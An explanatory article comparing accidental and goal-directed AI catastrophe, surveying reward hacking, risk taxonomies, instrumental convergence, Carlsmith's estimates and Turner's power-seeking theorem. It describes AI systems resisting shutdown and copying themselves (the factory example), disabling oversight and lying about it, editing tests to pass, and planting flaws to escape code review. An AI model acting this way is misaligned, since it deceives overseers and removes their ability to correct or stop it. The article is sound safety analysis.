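# Accidental and goal-directed AI catastrophe compared as routes to human extinction

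## What the two pathways are and how to tell them apart

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems cause, or help cause, the death of every human. People who study this disagree about how likely it is and how it would happen. In some accounts, an AI system pursues an aim that conflicts with human survival and works around attempts to stop it. In others, something breaks and the damage spreads without any person or machine directing it.

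Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of building factories. Engineers discover that it has been buying land under false names, and they prepare to shut it down. The system locks them out of its servers and copies itself elsewhere. When governments join the effort, it disables the people and equipment that could stop it, because they stand between it and more factories. This is a goal-directed catastrophe: an AI system steers toward some outcome and adjusts its actions when something blocks it. (Staying in operation would help with almost any goal, which is part of a thesis called instrumental convergence.)

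In an accidental catastrophe, an AI system or something it runs fails, and no person or AI is steering toward the harm or toward a goal that requires it. Suppose an AI system running a biological laboratory misreads a faulty sensor, opens the wrong valve and releases a modified organism into the open air. Nobody wanted the release, and nothing the system was doing depended on it. The organism then spreads as an untargeted destructive process, one that continues by itself without selecting its victims.

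An alarm that shut the valve would have ended the danger in the laboratory, but the factory system would have looked for a way round it. Neither case requires a machine that hates people. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an optimisation process can favour actions that damage human interests simply because its criterion takes too little account of them. They also argue that goal-directed behaviour differs from conscious intention.

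### Agents, goals and training by reward

An AI model is a trained program that makes predictions, writes text or chooses actions. An AI agent is a system, usually containing such a model, that can act on its own. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that can plan toward goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or handing work to other agents. A program told to "cut our electricity bill" is an agent if it picks its own steps, checks the results and continues without approval at each stage, while a chatbot that answers one question and stops is hardly one.

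There is less agreement on what it means for such a system to have a goal. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes "AI pursuing its own goals" among its risks. Some experts objected that AI has no true goals, and that any harm comes from human values imprinted on the model by training. Another counted any harmful action that humans did not intend as "pursuing a goal", even in a system that only imitates language. A further comment described an agent that draws up a checklist for a larger human task, such as moving a database, and pursues one item at the user's expense. The expert still considered that item an AI goal in conflict with a human one.

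Much of this disagreement is about where goals come from. For the question of extinction, a behavioural definition is enough. A system has a goal if its actions tend toward some outcome from many starting points and change when the old actions stop working. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, counts achieving goals "in spite of obstacles" among the capabilities relevant to losing control of AI. It likewise defines all those capabilities by observable behaviour, without assuming consciousness.

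A weakness of the behavioural definition is that an observer can find a goal behind almost any single output. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks in South Korea, where, according to the company's internal investigation, staff asked an AI tool for a phrase to rhyme with a slogan on a tumbler and got an offensive one. An observer could say that the tool pursued catchiness and succeeded, or that it produced a bad line and the company's approval process failed to catch it. Some of the seven people involved reportedly signed off without opening the attachments, and the offensive slogan was reportedly added later without being submitted for approval. One slogan is not enough to decide which description is better, and an observer would need to see what the tool does when circumstances change.

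Training can give a model goals that nobody intended. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times, score each attempt, and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score stands in for what the developers want, but it can do so poorly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. The robot could earn the reward by cleaning the office, but also by switching off its camera or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Real models do something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more likely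 to be right.

A model can also learn the wrong goal even when it is scored correctly throughout training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because going there had earned the same reward in training as getting the coin. Misalignment is the general name for a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended.

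How bad can a slightly wrong measure be? Sienicki and Sienicki give a short proof that bears on this. Let π stand for a policy, that is, a complete way of behaving. Let G_H(π) be the value of a policy by human standards and G_S(π) its value by the measure that the developers wrote down. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε, for any policy at all. Let π_H be the policy that is best by human standards and π_S the policy with the highest score. Then

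G_H(π_H) ≤ G_S(π_H) + ε ≤ G_S(π_S) + ε ≤ G_H(π_S) + 2ε.

The middle step holds because no policy scores higher than π_S. Picking the top scorer therefore loses at most 2ε, so a small error in the measure does only small damage. But the proof assumes that the error is at most ε "for any policy at all", and developers can compare the measure with their real wishes only on behaviour they have seen. A search for high scores may reach untested behaviour where the gap is much larger. The proof also doesn't help if G_H itself leaves out something that matters.

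Training a model by reward does not necessarily make it pursue its score single-mindedly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a learned policy need not maximise the criterion used to train it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, add that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, do not start out as optimisers and that developers have to train them to act like optimisers, which may not work.

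### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Writers on AI risk often shift between several very different outcomes. Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anybody survived. If the survivors could not have children, extinction would, strictly, occur only when the last of them died. A global catastrophe is severe worldwide harm from which humanity may well recover. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

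Sienicki and Sienicki name two existential outcomes that leave people alive. One is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never rebuild. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over where civilisation goes, though they might remain numerous and even prosperous. Unlike an argument for either of these outcomes, an argument for extinction has to show how everyone would die. People live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI-driven process that wrecks the world's institutions still needs some further mechanism to kill everyone who is left.

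The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control. An active loss of control would be a goal-directed event, but it would not necessarily kill anyone.

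### Two meanings of "accident"

Many writers define an AI accident as any harm that the developers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" and sorted them by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective, or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. The learning process may also be faulty even when the objective is right, as when a robot trained in an office does something dangerous in a factory. By this definition, the opening example of the factory-building system is an accident, because its makers never wanted it to seize anything. Amodei and colleagues preferred to discuss practical problems, but they counted the fear of a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective as part of the public debate about accidents.

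The broad meaning of "accidental" is still in use. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the word to unintended harm and note that a system can cause such harm while carrying out its assigned task effectively. Official language includes a similar usage. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists possible loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability.

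Other writers use the word "accident" more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes accidents from misuse and misalignment, and reserves the term for cases where people or AI systems cause harm without realising the consequences. Its example is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which was lost because of a missing hyphen. Hägele and colleagues likewise contrast "industrial accidents", which come from unpredictable misbehaviour, with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

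In the broad sense, an AI catastrophe is an accident if no human wanted it. The narrow sense also requires that the AI was not pursuing the harm or a goal that required it. Only the narrow sense can separate the two pathways, because nearly every AI takeover is also an accident in the broad sense. From here on, "accident" has the narrow meaning. Readers of the wider literature need to check which sense is meant, since an author who writes that most of the danger from AI is "accident risk" may be thinking of a takeover.

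### Krueger's objection to the word

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) attacked the sorting of existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. Krueger expects most of the risk to be structural, like climate change, arising from incentives and interactions among many actors, with reckless deployment as the default wherever regulation is absent. Krueger thinks calling the result an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. Krueger also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger expects the people responsible to be somewhat selfish and willing to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. Even the doom stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent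 early writer on AI risk, include developers racing each other and teams talking themselves into cutting corners.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied below the post that he could not see how the word "accident" absolves anyone, since people get blamed for accidents all the time. Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also thought the distinction was useful for newcomers, who tend to assume, even after many corrections, that talk of AI killing everyone must mean somebody using AI to kill everyone. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident.

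Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the terms had the opposite connotations. He argued that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point but thought that without the structural description, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

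Rob Bensinger, another writer on AI risk, thought the problem with "accident" was instead that it sounds minor, since breaking a plate is also an accident. He liked the proposed substitute, "recklessness", even less, because engineers who do not feel reckless would decide that the warning was for someone else, and the discussion would shift from the AI's properties to its makers' psychology. He also defended the dichotomy, at least as a way to separate outcomes that the developers intended from those they did not. On this view, if a would-be dictator builds an AI and loses control of it, the outcome counts as an accident, since the dictator's wishes no longer affect what happens.

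By the end of the exchange, Krueger had clarified that he objected mainly to the dichotomy, more than to either word, and Byrnes had agreed that "accident versus misuse" is a poor way to divide up extinction risk. Byrnes gave the counterexample of a war in which both sides have powerful AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, even though nobody need be a villain and the AI systems do what their generals asked.

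Krueger's complaint is strongest against the broad meaning of "accident", which concerns what people intended and so raises the question of what they should have known. The narrow meaning does not settle whether anyone is to blame. A company may be grossly negligent in running a laboratory whose AI system opens the wrong valve, and equally negligent in releasing a system that later takes over its servers. Competition may have pushed it both times. The two meanings can also classify the same case very differently. Bensinger calls the would-be dictator's runaway AI an accident, but under the narrow meaning it is clearly a goal-directed catastrophe.

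### Google DeepMind's four areas of risk

A more systematic scheme came from Google DeepMind two years later. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group the ways in which AI could do severe harm into four areas, chosen so that the risks in each call for similar countermeasures. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

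| Area | What happens | Main driver | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately directs the AI system to do harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | An AI system helps a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | An AI system gives confident answers that survive human checking, although it "knows" they are wrong |
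| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend and the AI system did not know would follow | The real world is complex | An AI system takes a joke for advice and recommends glue to keep cheese on a pizza |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities |

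Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by what the AI "knows", a word they use unusually broadly. They ask whether the reason for the harmful output was intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The system doesn't have to be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. For example, if an AI system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

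One of the paper's examples shows how broadly it uses "knowing". Developers train a system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it when they catch it trading on inside information, so it still earns rewards for insider trading they miss. Such training might select for a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. Shah and colleagues still class this as misalignment, because the fraud results from the rewards and what the model learned from them.

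These areas do not match the two pathways exactly. Misalignment is broader than goal-directed catastrophe. For example, a loan-scoring program that has learned to mark down applicants from a minority group counts as misaligned, though it pursues no goal and would not work around a correction. The closest match to goal-directed catastrophe is what the paper calls deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that people do not want, knows that they do not want it, and deliberately disempowers them to achieve it. Mistakes are narrower than accidents. The definition requires a short sequence of outputs, so an AI-run process that goes wrong slowly, over years, would fall under structural risks. Shah and colleagues write that the areas overlap and do not cover everything, and they treat both mistakes and structural risks as out of scope.

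### Critch and Tsimerman's decision tree

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies omnicides, events that kill all or almost all human beings, by intent, whereas the DeepMind scheme from the same year depends on knowledge. An omnicide is unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it. Otherwise, its category depends on whether states, institutions, individuals, or AI itself held that intent.

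The five categories cover every scenario, since an intent to kill either existed or did not. They can overlap, so Critch and Tsimerman place each scenario in the first category that fits, in the order just given. Because AI comes last, omnicide by AI includes only scenarios in which no human meant to kill on that scale. A massacre that a government and its AI system both intended is classified under states.

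Critch and Tsimerman's second rule is that an intent to kill some people makes an omnicide intentional, even if nobody meant to kill the rest. They extend the doctrine of transferred intent in homicide law, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders while killing the intended victim has murdered them too. In one of their stories, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen, hoping to trade the vaccine for its own safety. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies, which counts as intentional omnicide by an institution even though the company never planned extinction.

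The tree has two limitations for comparing the pathways. "Almost all" is much weaker than extinction, for the reasons given above. The tree also has no branch for foresight, so it puts an AI system that knows its project will starve everyone, and proceeds anyway, in the same class as a system that doesn't know. Shah and colleagues would call the knowing system misaligned and might call the ignorant one mistaken.

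### Two working tests

The two schemes thus differ on harm that a system foresees but does not aim at. It helps to ask two plainer questions about any case.

The first is whether the AI system aimed at the harm, foresaw it without aiming at it, or did not foresee it. A system aims at a harm if the harm is its goal or a step toward its goal, as disabling the engineers was for the factory system. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, draws a similar line between unsafe goal-directed behaviour and general mistakes. It counts behaviour as the former only if the agent's written reasoning, where there is any, shows a coordinated effort toward a harmful outcome.

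A model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it.

The second question is whether the system would find another way if somebody blocked it. Answering this relies less on the system's own account. The experimenters who moved the coin were asking something similar, and when the agent walked to the empty spot, it showed what it had learned to seek. The question applies to the AI system itself, not to whatever it has let loose, because a virus may evolve past a vaccine without anything steering it. The answer can be a matter of degree. A test may also mislead, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models now regularly recognise when they are being evaluated.

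The simplest case is Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake. An AI agent running a power grid doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power cut it did not foresee. An agent is steering toward a harm if it would cause that harm another way when the first way is blocked. If an operator had taken the line out of service beforehand, this agent would have sent the electricity by another route without burning anything out, so the power cut is an accident in both meanings of the word. In the DeepMind scheme, the case would be misalignment if the maintenance record had been in the agent's data and its training had taught it that burnt-out lines don't matter, because the reason for the harm would then be intrinsic.

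A system that cheats on its evaluation is harder to classify. Suppose a coding model must pass a set of tests and finds a way to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Amodei and colleagues would class this as an accident, since the designer's measure was at fault, while Shah and colleagues would class it as misalignment. The system is aiming at the score. The harm is that people trust a program or a model they should not, and that misplaced trust may be unforeseen or may be what makes the cheat work. The classification therefore depends on what the model does when developers close the loophole. The cheating was closer to a bad habit if the model then writes a correct program, but if it looks for another loophole, it is pursuing a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to worry about the second outcome, because penalising models for evading oversight can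 lead them to produce outputs that get past the monitor without doing the intended task. Shah and colleagues describe where that could lead. In their scenario, a model that has learned to get its code accepted, rather than to write good code, takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once it has wider permissions, it plants a flaw that lets it release code with no review at all.

Automated forces that escalate a war fit neither pathway well. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, rival states put fleets of drones in charge of their borders and program fixed "red lines" into them. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange keeps escalating. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult in practice and look weak to their own public, and the machines keep fighting while the populations die. Each fleet aims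 to harm its enemy and would find another way to reach an enemy target if something blocked it. But neither the fleets nor the governments aim to kill everyone, and removing the automatic triggers would end the escalation, because nothing in the system would work to restore them. Critch and Tsimerman apply the rule of transferred intent and call this intentional omnicide by states. It fits the structural area of the DeepMind scheme, since changing one side's conduct alone might not have prevented it, and it is close to the crossfire that Byrnes could not classify as either accident or misuse.

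In the last case, an AI takes farmland for solar panels to power machines, and people starve. Killing them is neither the goal nor a useful step toward it, though a capable system would certainly foresee the hunger. Critch and Tsimerman classify their own version, in which a whole economy of machines displaces farming, as unintentional omnicide. The answer to the question about blocking depends on who is behind the panels. If a single AI system responds to a ban by finding land in another country or getting the ban repealed, the catastrophe is goal-directed, even though killing was never part of the aim. If thousands of separate owners and machines each convert a field because it pays better than wheat, a ban on any one of them changes little, and there is no single system whose reaction anyone could test. Both versions could end in side-effect extinction, which no one aims at but which results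 from the steady pursuit of something else.

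## The argument that an AI pursuing a goal would end humanity

People who worry about a goal-directed catastrophe argue that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain power and to keep humans from interfering, and that humanity might not survive if it did so. Few of them expect anyone to build a machine whose purpose is to kill.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a system with a harmless goal may do harm. He claimed that a sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will tend to improve itself, guard its goals against modification, protect itself from harm, and acquire resources. He called these "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition leaves room for a remedy, and Omohundro ended the paper by discussing how designers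 might use these insights.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to another goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

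One of Bostrom's examples is a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Even if it places no value on its own existence, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then calculate no more digits. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because with a new one it would stop trying, and a reason to acquire more computers, because it could then calculate faster. A system built to cure a disease would have the same reasons, so an admirable goal does not guarantee that the system will let people switch it off.

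An AI with a modest goal could keep using resources even after achieving it. Bostrom considers a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, because each check makes success slightly more certain. But it would continue only if it had no better use for the effort, so even a small penalty for using resources could make it stop.

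Bostrom also notes that an agent with access to reliable advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that one without efficient technology may use up more resources than it gathers. He admits that other powerful agents complicate the reasoning in ways that people do not yet fully understand. His case is strongest for a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, which he calls a singleton.

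Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where "intelligence" means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. If this is right, a system clever enough to take over the world would not necessarily be wise enough to refrain. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom thought that a simple goal such as counting grains of sand would be easier to build in than human values, but he was writing in 2012, before the large language models that learn from human text.

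Bostrom's warning about extinction follows from the two theses together. An agent may cooperate with people because cooperation serves its goal. If it ever expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it will no longer have that reason to cooperate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Instrumental convergence does not by itself establish that anyone will build a dangerous system or that such a system would succeed. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022, written in 2021), Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to fill in the missing steps. He put a probability on each of six premises about what will happen by 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier premises are true.

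| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some of the misaligned agents seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows into the full disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
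| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

"Powerful" here means better than the best humans at work that brings power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The agents must also have accurate models of the world and be able to plan. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's premises, adds the precondition of situational awareness, meaning that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. "High-impact" means that the agents cause a trillion dollars of damage, according to *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of Carlsmith's figures.

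The calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. The running total is 21% after the premise about alignment, 14% after the one about power-seeking and 5.4% after disempowerment. Multiplying does not require the six events to be independent, because each figure is already conditional on the earlier ones.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, and *AI Probability Trees* notes that he no longer fully endorses the original figures for the separate steps. Developers are now openly trying to build capable agents, and treating the first two premises as certain, while leaving the others unchanged, is enough to bring the total to just under 10% (0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95).

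The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objected that splitting the risk into a chain of steps may push everyone toward low estimates, because it treats safety as the default and catastrophe as something that requires a series of events. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has raised a similar concern. Six steps with a probability of 80% each have a combined probability of 26%, so the method can make either catastrophe or safety look unlikely, depending on whether the steps are things that must go wrong or things that must go right.

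MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), a statement of the institute's position, is at the other end of the range. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. *The Problem* starts from superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, and treats nearly every later step in the argument as the default outcome. Carlsmith relies less on a sudden leap in capabilities or on one actor dominating the world, and he tries to avoid modelling AI systems as perfect maximisers.

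### From disempowerment to the death of everyone

Carlsmith estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which people could survive. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith defined it as the loss of humanity's future potential, so neither the 5% nor the 10% figure is an estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

To turn the argument into one about extinction, let q be the probability that everyone dies if AI systems fully disempower humanity. This factor replaces Carlsmith's last premise, because extinction is by definition an existential catastrophe. The chance of extinction by this route is then 0.054 × q, which is 2.7% if q is one half and about 0.5% if q is one tenth. A tenfold disagreement about q therefore changes the result as much as a tenfold disagreement about whether alignment is hard, though q gets far less attention in Carlsmith's argument.

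MIRI gives three reasons to think that q is high. One is that people are potential rivals, if only because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals. An AI that could easily eliminate all its rivals for good would probably do so. The other reasons are that people are made of, and live on, materials an AI could use for other purposes, and that rapid industrial growth could kill people as a side effect by making the planet uninhabitable.

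The argument from rivalry is most convincing before a takeover. The people who could build a second superintelligence are those with laboratories, chips and armies. Once a system controls all of these, a fishing village without electricity is hardly a rival. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would prefer plans in which other agents make few or no relevant decisions. That is a reason to take decisions away from people, but doing so need not involve killing them. The system would still kill the last survivors if this took very little effort and it placed no value on their lives, because then even a tiny remaining threat would outweigh any reason to spare them.

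MIRI argues that being useful to an AI might not keep people alive. The law of comparative advantage shows that even a party that is better at everything can gain from trading with a weaker one, but MIRI says the law fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading. Humans stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and many of the surplus horses were made into glue. MIRI argues that the survival of horses then depended on how much people cared about them. Horses did not die out, so the comparison suggests that q depends heavily on whether the AI cares about people even slightly.

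### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's argument is informal. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which proves a related result mathematically. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives a simplified account of the proof and then criticises how people use it.

The theorem is about the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. The model here has a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, and collects the reward that a reward function assigns to the state it is in. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

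Suppose an agent can either shut down or carry on. Shutting down takes it to state D, which it can never leave. Carrying on takes it to state A, where it can either stay for good or move permanently to B or C. The rewards for A, B, C and D are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A very patient agent goes to the state with a reward of 4, because it will spend nearly all its time there. In 6 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, that state is D and the agent shuts down, and in the other 18 it carries on.

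The proof starts with any assignment that favours shutting down, in which D has the 4. Swapping the rewards of D and A gives A the 4, so the agent carries on. Swapping D with B or C has the same effect, so every assignment that favours shutting down has three counterparts that favour carrying on. The general theorem applies to two actions that lead to separate regions which the agent cannot otherwise reach. If the futures open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after the other, then for every γ below 1, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second.

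Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect from s onward, with later rewards discounted, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns what the agent can still bring about. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If all 24 assignments are equally likely, D has a power of 2.5, because an agent stuck there gets whatever reward D has. A has a power of 3.75, because an agent there can reach the 4 in three quarters of the assignments and the 3 in the rest.

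The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally in a world with a known list of states, and trained systems may be far from optimal. It also counts reward functions without regard to which ones developers would produce, though developers do not choose them at random. "Power" in this sense is only the ability to collect reward, so a robot nurse with many ways to help its patients has a lot of power.

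The proof does not cover humans losing control. Turner and colleagues write that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They then conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". An argument from the theorem to catastrophe needs that conjecture or something like it.

### Thorstad's three claims

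Thorstad argues that the usual statements of instrumental convergence fail to distinguish claims of very different strength. The weakest, which he calls *goal realization*, is that some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* adds that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for an existential catastrophe needs the strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks that its defenders have mostly supported the weaker ones.

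An agent with several goals does not necessarily sacrifice the others for the one that power would help most. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, but few seriously harm others to get it, and hardly anyone tries to gain total control over humanity. Thorstad adds that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it.

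One argument for catastrophic goal pursuit is that developers will soon deploy many misaligned agents, which would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighed that harm. So the argument needs evidence that developers will deploy agents whose values are wrong in one of these ways.

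The argument's defenders point to badly specified rewards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone on Earth tumours so it can test its drugs. In an experiment, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see learned to put a bucket over its head. Defenders also point to systems that carry goals over wrongly to new situations. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys as well. In places with many keys, it collected them and left the chests shut. A system with bad goals might also hide them, and researchers still find it hard to tell what happens inside large models.

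Thorstad accepts that errors of this sort will occur and that some will escape detection, but he doubts that they will become large enough to cause a catastrophe. Russell's example assumes a system that must be given its goal as a bare formula, while language models already understand a great deal about what people mean. Thorstad gave the cancer task to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The best-known examples of wrongly learned goals come from very simple systems with narrow training. Thorstad thinks that broader training makes such errors rarer, and that no existing example comes close to what catastrophic goal pursuit would require.

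Thorstad has three objections to the use of Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that it supports the wrong premise. An agent's resistance to shutdown matters a great deal if the agent is already pursuing something catastrophic, but it does not show that the agent would pursue anything catastrophic to begin with. A preference for keeping options open also does not clearly give an agent a reason to disempower people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might close off options, since it could leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

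Thorstad also argues that developers could easily remove the danger that the theorem describes. They could replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In one state, for example, it might count sheep. In the small example above, replacing D with ten such states would give thirteen final states, and a patient agent would choose Dreamland under 10 out of every 13 assignments. If that result is to be taken seriously, designers can get most agents to retire to Dreamland by adding harmless states. If the result seems implausible because a sophisticated agent would see that the extra states make no difference, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

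The remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of arrangements of his values that favour a crime, without making him more likely to commit one. Whether a trained AI system could easily have had other values depends on its training, which the theorem leaves out.

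These objections seem right about the theorem, and the Dreamland example is especially hard to answer. They weaken Bostrom's original argument less, because it never relied on counting reward functions. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi would miss out on digits if it entered Dreamland, just as it would if somebody unplugged it. But Bostrom's argument, like the theorem, depends on facts about training that it does not contain. It gives no reason to expect training to produce a system with such a goal and nothing to restrain it.

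### Does moral understanding predict conduct?

Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is evidence of how a model answers a direct question. The model had no task to complete and no tools, and nothing depended on its answer. The plan was also obviously monstrous, and Russell had published the example in 2019, so the training data may well have included discussions of it. An agent at work might instead face a hard assignment with hundreds of steps and a shortcut that nobody has specifically forbidden.

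MIRI argues that a system can answer an ethics test as its developers wish "without thereby having human values". Training rewards certain outputs, which can include good answers to moral questions. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, describes how training could produce such a system. The people who score a model's behaviour sometimes mistakenly penalise an honest answer and reward a deceptive one that makes things look as if they are going well. A model trained this way could become better at both moral explanation and deception.

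Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, accepts part of Thorstad's point. As Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton imagined an AI system told to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in. But Hinton holds that a system can understand what people intend without caring about it. He thinks that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that a much smarter system would often take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done".

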